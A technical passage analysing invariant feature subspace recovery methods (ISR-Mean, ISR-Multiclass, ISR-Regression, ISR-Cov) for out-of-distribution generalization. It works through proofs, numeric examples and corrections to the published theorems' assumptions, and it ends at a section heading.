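PCA finds perpendicular directions in a set of points, and each eigenvalue is the variance of the points along its direction. ISR-Mean applies PCA to class means, one from each environment, so an eigenvalue measures how much the class mean varies between environments, regardless of how widely the examples scatter within each one. Most users of PCA keep the directions with the largest eigenvalues, but ISR-Mean keeps those with the smallest.

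In the running example, the class means are (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1), and their average is (1, 4/3, 1). Subtracting the average leaves

(0, 5/3, −1), (0, −1/3, 1), (0, −4/3, 0)

and the matrix C has rows

(0, 0, 0), (0, 14/9, −2/3), (0, −2/3, 2/3)

Its eigenvalues are about 1.91, 0.31 and 0, with eigenvectors (0, 0.88, −0.47), (0, 0.47, 0.88) and (1, 0, 0). Since d_c = 1, ISR-Mean keeps (1, 0, 0), which extracts x_1 = z_c. Logistic regression on x_1 then gives the optimal invariant predictor, which has 15.9% error in every environment.

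With this mixing matrix, we could have found the answer by eye, because the first coordinate of the class means is the same in all three environments. If the input is instead (z_c + z_1, z_1, z_2), the class means are (3, 2, 0), (1, 0, 2) and (0, −1, 1), and every coordinate varies. The first coordinate minus the second still equals 1 in every environment, so PCA returns a multiple of (1, −1, 0) with eigenvalue zero.

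### Proof of Theorem 1

Wang and colleagues state in Theorem 1 that exactly d_c eigenvalues are zero when there are E > d_s environments, each environment has unlimited data, and the spurious means satisfy a condition. The eigenvectors for those eigenvalues then recover the invariant subspace, and the fitted classifier is the optimal invariant predictor.

The proof starts from the formula for the class mean, x̄_e = Aμ_c + Bμ_e. Let μ̄ be the average of the spurious means. The average class mean is Aμ_c + Bμ̄, and subtracting it gives

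x̄_e − (Aμ_c + Bμ̄) = B(μ_e − μ̄)

The invariant part Aμ_c cancels because it is the same in every environment, so what remains lies in the span of B.

For any vector v, the variance of the projected class means is

vᵀCv = (1/E) Σ_e [vᵀB(μ_e − μ̄)]²

This is a sum of squares, so C has no negative eigenvalues, and v has eigenvalue zero exactly when vᵀB(μ_e − μ̄) = 0 for every e. Every invariant direction satisfies this condition because vᵀB = 0. To find which other directions satisfy it, let U be the matrix whose columns are the E centred means μ_e − μ̄, so that C = (1/E)BUUᵀBᵀ. The columns of B are linearly independent, so C has the same rank as U.

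The rank of U is at most d_s, because its columns have d_s entries. It is also at most E − 1, because its columns sum to zero, so any one of them is minus the sum of the others. If the spurious means are in general position, the rank is as large as these limits allow:

rank C = min(d_s, E − 1)

With E ≥ d_s + 1, this equals d_s. The centred class means then span the column space of B, so an eigenvector has eigenvalue zero only if it is orthogonal to every column of B. Such a vector is by definition an invariant direction, and there are d − d_s = d_c linearly independent ones. The theorem's last claim, about the classifier, follows because ERM on any basis of the invariant directions gives the optimal invariant predictor.

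The published proof contains two slips that do not affect the result. C has d_c zero eigenvalues, so it is only positive semi-definite, not positive-definite as stated. When E > d_s, the class means before centring have rank d_s + 1 (as long as μ_c is not zero), not d_s as given. In the running example, for instance, the three class means are linearly independent.

### Where the extra environment goes

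ISR-Mean needs d_s + 1 environments to find d_s spurious dimensions because the class means lie on a flat of dimension d_s, and it takes d_s + 1 points to fix such a flat, just as it takes two to fix a line and three to fix a plane. The flat passes through the point Aμ_c and runs parallel to the columns of B. In the running example it is the plane x_1 = 1. The invariant directions are perpendicular to the flat. (Wang and colleagues call them its "tangent subspace", but their construction uses the perpendicular one.) The first environment only locates the flat, and each later one can add one direction within it. A learner who already knew Aμ_c could subtract it from the class means and would need only d_s environments.

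Skipping the centring step would not reduce the number of environments needed. Without centring, a vector v has eigenvalue zero only if vᵀx̄_e is zero in every environment, not just constant across them. No vector in the running example meets this stricter condition. In a model with several invariant features, some vectors do. But if vᵀB = 0 and vᵀx̄_e = 0, then vᵀAμ_c = 0 too, so vᵀx has mean zero in both classes. Its variance is also the same in both classes, so vᵀx contains no information about the label.

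The negative class does not help either, because its means in this model are −x̄_e, so the differences between environments are the same vectors with the sign reversed. Wang and colleagues (2023) attribute this to the mirror-image means and note that additional classes can reduce the number of environments needed when the class means do not have to mirror each other.

### The exact condition on the spurious means

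The proof requires U to have rank d_s; that is, the spurious means must affinely span all d_s dimensions. The running example meets this condition because the three points (2, 0), (0, 2) and (−1, 1) do not lie on a line.

This condition is necessary as well as sufficient for recovering the subspace. Suppose the spurious means lie on a lower-dimensional flat. Then some nonzero vector q is perpendicular to all the differences between them, so qᵀz_e has the same class mean in every environment. Since R is invertible, there is a vector v with vᵀx = qᵀz_e. This v has eigenvalue zero, but vᵀx is a purely spurious feature.

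The two papers on ISR state a condition different from the span condition. The 2022 paper assumes, following Rosenfeld and colleagues, that no spurious mean is an affine combination of the others. The 2023 paper assumes that the means are affinely independent, which means the same thing. This condition is equivalent to the span condition only when E = d_s + 1.

With fewer environments, the papers' condition can hold, but the means cannot span the space. In the running example, the means of environments 1 and 2 satisfy the condition because any two distinct points are affinely independent, but they span only a line.

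With more environments, the papers' condition always fails, as it does in the theorem on IRM. To see why, take d_s + 2 means and look for coefficients k_i, not all zero, with Σ_i k_i = 0 and Σ_i k_i μ_i = 0. These are d_s + 1 linear equations in d_s + 2 unknowns, so a nonzero solution exists. Dividing by a nonzero coefficient k_j and rearranging expresses μ_j as an affine combination of the other means. Suppose, for example, that we add a fourth environment with spurious mean (0, 0) to the running example. Then

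(0, 0) = ½(2, 0) − ½(0, 2) + (−1, 1)

and the coefficients sum to 1, which the assumption forbids. But the extra environment does no harm. The eigenvalues become 1.44, 0.43 and 0, and the last eigenvector is still (1, 0, 0).

As literally stated, Theorem 1 therefore covers only E = d_s + 1, although Wang and colleagues claim it for all E > d_s and test the algorithm with up to ten environments and five spurious dimensions. Replacing their assumption with the span condition gives the theorem they evidently intended, and the rest of the proof is unchanged.

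The environments that the papers' wording excludes are useful because they let a learner check whether it has enough environments. With three environments in the running example, C has two positive eigenvalues, the most that three points can produce, so a learner who did not know d_s could not tell whether there were two spurious dimensions or more. With the fourth environment, C could have three positive eigenvalues but still has only two. If the means are in general position, this shows that d_s = 2.

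Zhou and colleagues express the span condition in their own model through the matrix

F = Σ_{e<e′} (μ_e − μ_e′)(μ_e − μ_e′)ᵀ

and require it to have full rank. Expanding the products shows that F = E·UUᵀ, so the matrix that ISR-Mean decomposes is C = BFBᵀ/E².

They also warn that large shifts in individual features can leave some combination of them almost unchanged. Suppose the third spurious mean in the running example were (1.05, 1.05). Each spurious feature would still vary by 2 between environments, but their sum would be 2, 2 and 2.1 in the three environments, and the smallest positive eigenvalue of C would be about 0.001. Any positive eigenvalue is enough for recovery with unlimited data, but in a real sample, noise can easily hide one this small.

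### No condition on the variances

The spurious variances σ_e² do not appear in C, so ISR-Mean works whether they are equal, different or unknown. Wang and colleagues present ISR-Mean as needing d_s + 1 environments, the same number as IRM, but with fewer assumptions. When the spurious variances differ, however, IRM can need d_s + 2 environments, while ISR-Mean still needs only d_s + 1.

In the running example, IRM's global minimum for all three environments still includes the spurious feature 0.267z_1 + 0.8z_2. The class mean of this feature is 0.53 in environments 1 and 3 but 1.6 in environment 2, so ISR-Mean excludes it.

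### Too few environments

When E ≤ d_s, C has only E − 1 positive eigenvalues, and the other d − (E − 1) are zero. Because more than d_c eigenvalues are zero, their eigenvectors span some spurious directions as well as the invariant ones.

Suppose the learner has only environments 1 and 2. The class means (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2) differ by (0, 2, −2), so C has one positive eigenvalue, 2, with an eigenvector along (0, 1, −1). Every vector perpendicular to that one has eigenvalue zero. These vectors form a plane, spanned by the invariant direction (1, 0, 0) and by (0, 1, 1), which extracts

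x_2 + x_3 = z_c + z_1 + z_2

The class mean of this feature is 3 in both environments, since z_1 + z_2 has class mean 2 in each, so by ISR-Mean's criterion the feature is as invariant as z_c. If the spurious mean in a test environment is (−2, −2), the feature's class mean there is 1 − 2 − 2 = −3. With spurious variance 1, a classifier that uses the sign of this feature misclassifies 4.2% of examples in environment 1 and 95.8% in the test environment.

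In the training data, this feature's class variance is 3 in environment 1 and 9 in environment 2, so a method that compared covariances could reject it. If the learner has environments 1 and 3 instead, the leftover spurious feature is z_1 + 3z_2. It has class mean 2 and variance 10 in both environments, so no method could distinguish it from an invariant feature.

### Two ways to treat the leftover directions

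The 2022 algorithm keeps d_c eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. With environments 1 and 2, it must therefore pick one vector from a plane in which all vectors have eigenvalue zero, and the choice depends on rounding error and the eigenvalue routine. More data from these environments would not settle the choice, because two points differ along only one direction however precisely we measure them.

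In an appendix on the case E ≤ d_s, the 2023 paper recommends removing only the E − 1 directions with positive eigenvalues, which are the ones observed to vary. Here that means removing (0, 1, −1) and fitting a classifier on z_c and z_c + z_1 + z_2. With squared loss, which has a closed-form solution, the score is proportional to 5z_c + 2z_1 + 2z_2.

The table compares this score with three of the vectors the 2022 algorithm might pick. The test environment has spurious mean (−2, −2) and spurious variance 1.

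| Directions kept | Error, environment 1 | Error, environment 2 | Error, test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 rule, picks (1, 0, 0) | 15.9% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 2022 rule, picks (0, 1, 1) | 4.2% | 15.9% | 95.8% |
| 2022 rule, picks (3, −1, −1) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2023 rule, keeps the whole plane | 5.9% | 11.7% | 69.9% |

The 2022 rule can produce the optimal invariant predictor by luck, but it can also produce (3, −1, −1), which extracts 2z_c − z_1 − z_2. That feature has mean zero in both classes, so the classifier does no better than chance. A random pick has probability zero of being exactly right, because only one of the infinitely many directions in the plane is invariant. Training error can't be used to identify the better directions, because (0, 1, 1) does at least as well as the invariant direction in both environments.

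The 2023 rule gives a definite answer and never discards an invariant direction. But it keeps all the leftover directions, and ERM will use them if they predict the label in training. In this example the rule has no effect, since ERM with squared loss on the full input from environments 1 and 2 gives the same score. The average spurious mean (1, 1) happens to be perpendicular to the difference (2, −2), so ERM already puts no weight on the direction that the rule removes.

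In general, the 2023 rule protects against shifts that keep the spurious mean on the affine span of the training means, even far outside the range of the training environments, because the directions it keeps have a constant class mean there. For example, environments 1 and 3 have spurious means (2, 0) and (−1, 1), which lie on a line that also passes through (−10, 4). In a test environment with spurious mean (−10, 4) and variance 1, the 2023 rule has an error of 11.8%, the same as in training. ERM with squared loss on the full input has an error of 35.9%, which approaches 100% further along the line. The 2023 rule offers no protection off the line, because its score still puts weight on z_1 + 3z_2.

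The 2023 rule is therefore the better choice for a learner with too few environments, but it appears only in the 2023 paper's appendix. The paper's pseudocode instead removes the top d_s eigenvectors, including some with eigenvalue zero when E ≤ d_s. This is the same as keeping the bottom d_c, because eigenvectors are perpendicular to each other, although the paper says the two differ, so the pseudocode makes the same arbitrary choice as the 2022 version. The old algorithm also gives the new rule if d_s is set to E − 1. Wang and colleagues did this in their 2022 experiments on image and text datasets, which had two environments each, so they set d_s = 1 and removed a single direction.

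### What global convergence means

Wang and colleagues say that ISR-Mean, unlike IRM, is guaranteed to converge to a global optimum. They argue that computing class means and selecting eigenvectors involve no optimization, and that the final logistic regression is convex. PCA can be posed as a non-convex search for the directions of greatest variance, but standard linear algebra solves it exactly. The whole method takes about as much computation as ERM plus one eigendecomposition.

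IRM has no such guarantee. The positive result of Rosenfeld and colleagues holds only if training solves a non-convex problem, which took careful tuning in their simulations. ISR-Mean has no penalty to tune and does not depend on a starting point, so when the span condition holds, Theorem 1 describes the classifier that the algorithm returns.

The guarantee covers only computation. ISR-Mean solves two problems in sequence rather than minimizing a single overall measure of invariance, and the convexity of the second problem does not help if the first returns the wrong subspace. With environments 1 and 2, the 2023 rule easily reaches its global optimum, but that optimum is a classifier that gets about 70% of examples in the test environment wrong.

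## Several classes or a continuous target

ISR-Mean compares the means of only one class. When there are several classes, the means of the others can make up for missing environments. *Invariant Feature Subspace Recovery for Multi-Class Classification* (Balasubramaniam, Wang and Zhao, 2022) proposed ISR-Multiclass, which uses these means. *Efficient invariant feature subspace recovery for domain generalization* (Balasubramaniam, 2023) added ISR-Regression for continuous targets, where there are no classes to compare. The 2023 paper by Wang and colleagues covers both algorithms.

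### Counting differences

Suppose there are k classes. Class y has its own invariant mean μ_y, the same in every environment, and a spurious mean μ_ye that depends on the environment as well. The variances are as before. The mean of class y in environment e is then Aμ_y + Bμ_ye, and the difference between two environments is

x̄_ye − x̄_ye′ = B(μ_ye − μ_ye′)

which lies in the span of B. The comparison has to stay within one class, because the difference between two classes also contains A(μ_y − μ_y′).

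For each class, as in ISR-Mean, the first environment only locates the flat that contains the class means, so E environments supply at most k(E − 1) independent differences. Recovery requires d_s of them, which gives

E ≥ ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With ten spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean needs eleven environments, while ISR-Multiclass can succeed with three if there are five classes and with two if there are ten. Two is the minimum however many classes there are, because a single environment supplies no differences.

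### The algorithm

1. For each class, stack the E class means as the rows of a matrix.
2. Apply PCA to each matrix and keep the E − 1 eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues.
3. Put the eigenvectors from all classes side by side in one matrix with k(E − 1) columns.
4. Compute the singular value decomposition of this matrix, which ranks perpendicular directions by how strongly the columns point along them. Keep the top d_s directions as the estimate of the span of B.
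5. Project the data onto the null space of those directions and fit a linear classifier.

Steps 3 and 4 combine the results from each class into one projection for all examples. We could not use a separate projection for each class at test time, because the class is unknown.

In the running example d_s = 2, so two environments might be enough with two classes. Suppose we use environments 1 and 2 and keep the positive class means at (1, 3, 0) and (1, 1, 2). We drop the mirror-image assumption and give the negative class spurious means of (−2, 0) and (0, 0), so its class means are (−1, −3, 0) and (−1, −1, 0). PCA finds the direction (0, 1, −1) in the positive class and (0, 1, 0) in the negative class. The combined matrix has singular values 1.31, 0.54 and 0, and the zero value corresponds to (1, 0, 0), the invariant direction.

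If the two classes were mirror images, their differences would be equal except for the sign. Both classes would then give the direction (0, 1, −1), and the singular values would be 1.41, 0 and 0. This symmetry nearly doubles the number of environments needed, from ⌈d_s/2⌉ + 1 to d_s + 1.

Step 2 can fail when there are many environments. The means of one class vary in at most d_s directions, so if E − 1 is larger than d_s, some of the eigenvectors the algorithm keeps have eigenvalue zero and may be invariant directions. With four environments in the running example, the algorithm keeps all three eigenvectors for both classes. The three singular values are then all 1.41, so they don't distinguish (1, 0, 0) from the spurious directions. One fix is to keep only eigenvectors with positive eigenvalues. Another is to add the k covariance matrices of the class means and decompose the sum once, since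 a direction has eigenvalue zero in the sum only if it has eigenvalue zero in every class.

### The condition on the means

Having k(E − 1) differences is enough only if they point in sufficiently different directions. Wang and colleagues try to guarantee this with their Assumption 4, which requires the span of all the spurious means μ_ye, over all classes and environments, to have dimension min(Ek, d_s). The assumption is too weak. Take two spurious features, two classes and two environments, with these spurious means:

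| | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | (0, 1) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Class 2 | (0, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |

The four means span the plane, so Assumption 4 holds, and there are as many environments as Theorem 3 requires. But in each class, the difference between the two environments' means is (1, 0). The second spurious feature, z_2, has mean 1 in class 1 and mean 0 in class 2 in both environments, so comparing class means across environments cannot distinguish it from an invariant feature.

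The published algorithm must still remove two directions here, and it picks the second one arbitrarily. Removing only the direction that varies leaves z_c and z_2. If the invariant means are ±1 and all variances are 1, the best classifier on those two features misclassifies 13.2% of training examples, compared with 15.9% for the optimal invariant predictor. In a new environment where the two classes swap their means for z_2, the two-feature classifier's error rises to 25.1%.

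The binary model is also a counterexample. In environments 1 and 2 of the running example, the spurious means ±(2, 0) and ±(0, 2) span the plane, but for each class the difference between the two environments' means lies along (1, −1). Assumption 4 therefore does not exclude the symmetry that ISR-Multiclass was meant not to require.

The mistake is to measure the means from the origin. Class means locate the span of B only through their differences, so moving all the means of a class by the same amount should not matter, but it can change their span. What recovery requires is that the differences within classes,

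μ_ye − μ_ye′ for all classes y and all pairs of environments e, e′

together span all d_s dimensions. This condition is both necessary and sufficient, by the same argument as for ISR-Mean, and with one class it reduces to the span condition there. (Assumption 4 does not reduce to affine independence when k = 1, although the paper says it does. The points (1, 0) and (2, 0) are affinely independent but span only a line.) The published proof of Theorem 3 shows that fewer than ⌈d_s/k⌉ + 1 environments cannot be enough. It relies on Assumption 4 for the converse.

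If the means of each class vary independently, the differences satisfy the condition almost surely once there are enough of them. The main practical exception is an environment that shifts every class in the same way, as in the table. A camera with a warm tint might change the colours of cows and camels alike. If all the environments differ in this way, extra classes do not help and the requirement goes back to d_s + 1.

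### Tests with several classes

Wang and colleagues tested ISR-Multiclass on synthetic data with five invariant and five spurious features, two to seven classes, and 10,000 examples per environment. They drew the means at random for each class separately and made the spurious features ten times larger in scale than the invariant ones, so regularization favors using them. They randomized the spurious features at test time and compared each method with an oracle trained on data randomized in the same way. ISR-Multiclass needed roughly the predicted number of environments to reach the oracle's error, about three with three classes and two with five or more. With six or seven classes and fewer than five environments, ISR-Mean and ERM both had higher error. The experiment confirms the predicted count, but it could not have revealed the problem with Assumption 4 because each class had its own random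 means.

The other test used a ten-class version of Colored MNIST from *Invariance Principle Meets Information Bottleneck for Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Ahuja, Caballero and colleagues, 2021). Each digit has its own colour. In one training environment, every image has its digit's colour. In the other, 90% do and the rest are coloured at random. In the test environment, all colours are random. Wang and colleagues trained neural networks in four ways and then applied ISR-Multiclass to the features in the last layer. Two of the four methods, IB-ERM and IB-IRM, add an "information bottleneck", a penalty on the variance of the features. The table gives the average test accuracy and the accuracy on the ten digit-colour combinations where the classifier did worst.

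| Training method | Average, before | Average, after ISR | Worst ten, before | Worst ten, after ISR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 58.2% | 78.5% | 2.4% | 39.6% |
| IB-ERM | 70.6% | 81.4% | 10.1% | 42.6% |
| IRM | 73.9% | 82.0% | 25.7% | 45.4% |
| IB-IRM | 77.8% | 83.0% | 32.1% | 49.2% |

ISR-Multiclass improved every network's accuracy, and raised ERM's by 20 points. The best combination is still 16 points below an oracle trained on randomly coloured digits, which gets 99.0%. One likely reason is that the class means are noisy. Only about 2,000 training images have random colours, which leaves around 20 for each unusual pairing of digit and colour.

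The comparison with plain ERM also overstates the algorithm's contribution, because ISR-Multiclass used each image's colour as the environment label in place of the two original environments. This gave it labels that identify the spurious attribute. IRM reached 73.9% with the same labels in this experiment, whereas Ahuja and colleagues got 61.5% from IRM with the original two environments. Much of the gain over ERM may therefore come from the labels.

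### Regression

A continuous target has no classes within which to compare means. ISR-Regression compares the overall mean of x in each environment instead, and this requires a different model:

z_c ~ N(μ_c, σ_c²I)

y = w_cᵀz_c + b_c

z_e = W_e z_c + b_e

Here the invariant features determine the target, and they also influence the spurious features through a matrix W_e and an offset b_e that change with the environment. The input is x = Az_c + Bz_e as before, so its mean in environment e is

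E[x | e] = Aμ_c + Bμ_e, with μ_e = W_eμ_c + b_e

This has the same form as the class mean in ISR-Mean, so PCA on the overall means finds the invariant directions if the μ_e affinely span all d_s dimensions, which requires d_s + 1 environments. The last step is a linear regression of y on the projected data. If z_c has mean 1 and the μ_e are the three spurious means of the running example, the overall means are (1, 3, 0), (1, 1, 2) and (1, 0, 1), and the invariant direction is again (1, 0, 0).

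### The price of using overall means

The first line of the model has no environment index, so the distribution of the invariant features must be the same in every environment. PCA needs only their mean to stay fixed, but this is still a strong requirement. If z_c has mean 2 instead of 1 in environment 3, the overall mean there becomes (2, 1, 1). The three environment means then agree only along the direction (1, 1, 1), which extracts 2z_c + z_1 + z_2. ISR-Regression would treat this mixture as invariant.

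Classification can handle class proportions that vary between environments. If one country has more cows than another, the overall mean of the shape features differs, but the mean among cows does not. Regression cannot handle the equivalent shift in the target. Since y is a linear function of z_c, the model even implies that the average target is equal in all environments. This is easy to check, and the model is wrong if the averages differ.

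Other methods avoid this restriction but have other requirements. Ahuja and colleagues restate the guarantee for IRM in linear regression, which lets the distribution of the invariant features change arbitrarily but requires more than 2d environments. In the running example that means at least seven, against three for ISR-Regression. *Weighted Risk Invariance* (Wong, Gleason and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of hospitals that have different shares of smokers but the same relation between smoking and lung cancer. Its method reweights the training examples so that the invariant features have the same effective distribution in each pair of environments, then requires the weighted losses to be equal. The paper proves that, in a linear regression model where the spurious features are effects of the target, more than d_s environments in general position are enough to remove those features.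 However, the weights depend on the density of the invariant features, which the learner has to estimate while it is still looking for those features.

### What the regression theorem adds to ERM

In the model of ISR-Regression, ERM already finds the optimal invariant predictor. The target has no noise, so this predictor has zero error, and with unlimited data ERM will return some linear predictor with zero error in every training environment. Let such a predictor have weights p on z_c, weights q on z_e and intercept r. Its average prediction must equal the average target in each environment:

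pᵀμ_c + qᵀμ_e + r = w_cᵀμ_c + b_c

Everything except qᵀμ_e is constant, so qᵀμ_e must be constant too. If the μ_e meet the span condition, q is zero and the predictor ignores the spurious features. ERM often needs fewer environments than ISR-Regression because ERM must also match the target for every value of z_c. When d_s ≤ d_c, two environments are enough if W_1 − W_2 has full rank. Ahuja and colleagues likewise list ERM as successful in linear regression when the invariant features contain all the information about the target.

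ISR-Regression is useful in more cases than its theorem suggests. *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020) shows that ERM remains biased even with unlimited data when some features are effects of the target or share a hidden cause with it. This would happen, for example, if a spurious feature measured a noisy target. ISR-Regression still finds the invariant directions in such cases as long as μ_c is constant, because the formula E[x | e] = Aμ_c + Bμ_e holds no matter how the spurious features arise.

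### Tests of ISR-Regression

Wang and colleagues generated synthetic data from their regression model, with five invariant features and three to six spurious ones, and scaled the spurious features up by a factor of 50. ISR-Regression matched the oracle from about d_s + 1 environments, though not always at exactly that number when d_s was five or six. With fewer than d_s environments, it still had lower error than ERM and IRMv1. Since the target is noiseless, ERM's error probably comes more from how it was trained than from a lack of environments, because a regularized model can use features that large with very small weights.

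ISR-Regression also did better than ERM on two datasets not generated from the model. On rotated Fashion MNIST, the task is to predict the angle of a clothing image, and redder images tend to have larger angles in training. ISR-Regression had a root mean squared error of 0.247, compared with 0.262 for ERM and 0.112 for the oracle. On Law School, the task is to predict students' undergraduate grades, and one gender has higher grades in the training data. ISR-Regression had an R² of 0.239, compared with 0.224 for ERM and 0.321 for the oracle.

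Both datasets break the assumption that the average target is the same in every environment. The environments are levels of redness in one dataset and genders in the other, and each is linked to the target by design in the training data. Theorem 4 therefore does not apply to either dataset, and PCA may remove directions that a good predictor needs.

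## Recovery from class covariances

ISR-Mean can find at most one more spurious direction from each new environment, because a class mean is a single point. ISR-Cov uses class covariances, which describe how the examples spread in every direction, so it can find all the spurious directions from two environments, provided the spurious variance differs between them.

### The four steps

Wang and colleagues describe the algorithm as follows.

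1. In each environment, compute the covariance Σ_e of the positive examples. Choose two environments with different covariances and subtract one from the other to get ΔΣ = Σ_1 − Σ_2.
2. Compute the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of ΔΣ.
3. Keep the d_c eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are smallest in absolute value.
4. Project the data onto these eigenvectors and fit a classifier, as in ISR-Mean.

In the running example, the class covariances of environments 1 and 2 have rows

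(1, 1, 0), (1, 2, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, 1, 0), (1, 5, 0), (0, 0, 4)

and their difference is diag(0, −3, −3), the matrix with these numbers on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The only eigenvector with eigenvalue zero is (1, 0, 0), up to scale, so ISR-Cov extracts x_1 = z_c and the last step gives the optimal invariant predictor. With the same two environments, ISR-Mean could not distinguish z_c from z_c + z_1 + z_2.

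If the input is instead (z_c + z_1, z_1, z_2), the difference has rows

(−3, −3, 0), (−3, −3, 0), (0, 0, −3)

with eigenvalues −6, −3 and 0. The eigenvector for zero is a multiple of (1, −1, 0), which is again the invariant direction.

Step 3 uses absolute values because an eigenvalue of ΔΣ is a change in variance, which can be positive or negative. Here the spurious variance rises from 1 to 4, so the spurious eigenvalues are negative. An algorithm that kept the direction with the lowest eigenvalue would return a spurious direction, with eigenvalue −3. If we subtracted the covariances in the opposite order, the eigenvalues would be 0, 3 and 3, and the same algorithm would return the invariant direction. With absolute values, the order makes no difference. ISR-Mean does not have this problem, because its matrix has no negative eigenvalues.

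### Proof of Theorem 2

Theorem 2 of Wang and colleagues assumes unlimited data, an invertible mixing matrix and at least two environments with different spurious variances. It states that exactly d_c eigenvalues of ΔΣ are zero, their eigenvectors recover the invariant subspace, and the fitted classifier is the optimal invariant predictor.

Take two environments with σ_1² ≠ σ_2². Subtracting their class covariances gives

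ΔΣ = (σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_1²BBᵀ) − (σ_c²AAᵀ + σ_2²BBᵀ) = (σ_1² − σ_2²)BBᵀ

The invariant part cancels because it is the same in both environments. A vector v therefore has eigenvalue zero exactly when BBᵀv = 0. Multiplying by vᵀ turns this equation into

vᵀBBᵀv = ‖Bᵀv‖² = 0

so Bᵀv must be zero, which makes v an invariant direction. Conversely, every invariant direction has Bᵀv = 0 and hence eigenvalue zero. There are d_c linearly independent invariant directions, so exactly d_c eigenvalues are zero. The other d_s all have the sign of σ_1² − σ_2². The claim about the classifier follows as it did for ISR-Mean.

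This argument does not use the spurious means, so they can lie on a line, coincide or all be zero. It also does not require the invariant covariance to be spherical, since any fixed matrix in place of σ_c²I would cancel too.

The proof of ISR-Cov uses a single class, so it applies unchanged to the k-class model in Wang and colleagues' 2023 paper, although they list ISR-Cov only for binary classification. The proof does not apply to their regression model, where the correlation between invariant and spurious features changes with the environment.

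### Why one environment is not enough

Wang and colleagues point out that no algorithm can succeed with fewer than two environments, because one environment is not enough to tell invariant features from spurious ones. In environment 1 of the running example, the positive class has mean 1 for z_c, 2 for z_1 and 0 for z_2, all with variance 1. The same data could arise if z_1 were the invariant feature and z_c and z_2 were spurious, but the optimal invariant predictor would then be 4z_1 instead of 2z_c. No method can be right in both cases, since the data are the same. A learner that guessed z_1 would misclassify 2.3% of examples in environment 1, but 84.1% in environment 3.

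The same ambiguity arises for any parameters. With one environment, we can always transform the input linearly so that both classes have covariance I. Any rotation of the transformed input also has covariance I, so any d_c perpendicular directions in it could be the invariant ones.

Environments 1 and 3 have the same class covariance, so having both gives ISR-Cov no more information than having one. The difference between their covariances is the zero matrix, so every direction has eigenvalue zero.

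### Why the covariance must come from one class

Suppose we skipped the labels and computed the covariance of all examples in an environment. The class means are m and −m, where m = Aμ_c + Bμ_e, and the label has variance 1 − (2η − 1)² = 4η(1 − η). The overall covariance is therefore

Cov[x | e] = Σ_e + 4η(1 − η)mmᵀ

The extra term changes with the environment whenever the spurious mean does. If we subtract the overall covariances of two environments and multiply by an invariant direction v, what remains is

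4η(1 − η)(vᵀAμ_c)(m_1 − m_2)

When the spurious means differ, this is zero only if vᵀAμ_c = 0, and then vᵀx has the same distribution in both classes. So the invariant directions that help predict the label are the ones that no longer have eigenvalue zero.

For environments 1 and 2 of the running example, the difference between the overall covariances has rows

(0, 2, −2), (2, 5, −2), (−2, −2, −7)

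and its eigenvalues are about 6.2, −0.5 and −7.7. None is zero. The eigenvector for −0.5 is proportional to (1, −0.43, −0.18), which extracts roughly 0.57z_c − 0.43z_1 − 0.18z_2. The positive class has a mean of −0.28 on this feature in environment 1 and 0.22 in environment 2, so the feature is nearly useless even on the training data.

We can use examples from both classes if we first subtract each class's mean from its examples. In the Gaussian model the two classes have the same covariance, so pooling the centered examples estimates the same Σ_e from more data.

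### How much the spherical covariance contributes

Two environments suffice in Theorem 2 because the spurious covariance is σ_e²I, so all the spurious variances change together. Suppose instead that environment e has a general spurious covariance matrix S_e. The difference between two class covariances is then

Σ_1 − Σ_2 = B(S_1 − S_2)Bᵀ

The invariant part still cancels, so every invariant direction still has eigenvalue zero. Other directions may have eigenvalue zero as well. Because the columns of B are linearly independent, v has eigenvalue zero exactly when (S_1 − S_2)Bᵀv = 0, and the vectors that satisfy this equation form a subspace of dimension

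d_c + d_s − rank(S_1 − S_2)

Two environments are therefore enough if and only if S_1 − S_2 has full rank. If the covariances are spherical, S_1 − S_2 is a multiple of the identity matrix, so it has full rank unless it is zero. The same is true if the covariances differ only in scale, meaning that S_e = σ_e²S_0 for some fixed invertible covariance matrix S_0.

Generic changes also satisfy the condition. S_1 − S_2 lacks full rank only if its determinant is zero, which has probability zero if the entries of the two matrices vary independently and continuously. But real changes often have structure. Suppose z_1 is the colour of the ground in a photograph and z_2 is the distance to the animal. A country with more varied vegetation has a larger variance in z_1, but there is no reason for the variance of z_2 to change with it.

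We can see what goes wrong in a variant of the running example. The means and the mixing matrix stay the same, but the spurious covariances in environments 1, 2 and 3 are now I, diag(4, 1) and diag(1, 4), respectively.

| Environments | S difference | Class covariance difference | Directions with eigenvalue zero | Undetected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | diag(−3, 0) | diag(0, −3, 0) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1) | z_2 |
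| 1 and 3 | diag(0, −3) | diag(0, 0, −3) | (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) | z_1 |
| 2 and 3 | diag(3, −3) | diag(0, 3, −3) | (1, 0, 0) | none |

Environments 1 and 2 have different class covariances, which is all the first step of ISR-Cov requires. But the invariant direction and the direction (0, 0, 1), which extracts z_2, both have eigenvalue zero. Since d_c = 1, the published algorithm will keep one arbitrary vector from the plane these two directions span. A more cautious approach would be to keep the whole plane and fit a classifier on z_c and z_2. With squared loss, the classifier's score is proportional to 2z_c + z_2, and its error is 18.6% in environment 1 and 3.7% in environment 2. If the spurious mean of environment 2 changes sign, the error there is 50%.

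Environments 2 and 3 are enough for recovery because each spurious feature's variance differs between them. The variance of z_1 falls and that of z_2 rises, so the difference between their covariances has eigenvalues 3, −3 and 0. Ranking by absolute value is essential here because 0 is the middle eigenvalue whichever covariance we subtract.

A learner can partly check the spherical assumption from the data. If it holds, the nonzero eigenvalues of ΔΣ all have the same sign, and with three or more environments all the differences between class covariances are multiples of one matrix. The table violates both conditions. But with only environments 1 and 2, the learner would see only one nonzero eigenvalue, which is negative, just as it would if the model were spherical and had one spurious feature. A learner who knew that d_s = 2 would notice that a second nonzero eigenvalue was missing.

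### Combining several pairs of environments

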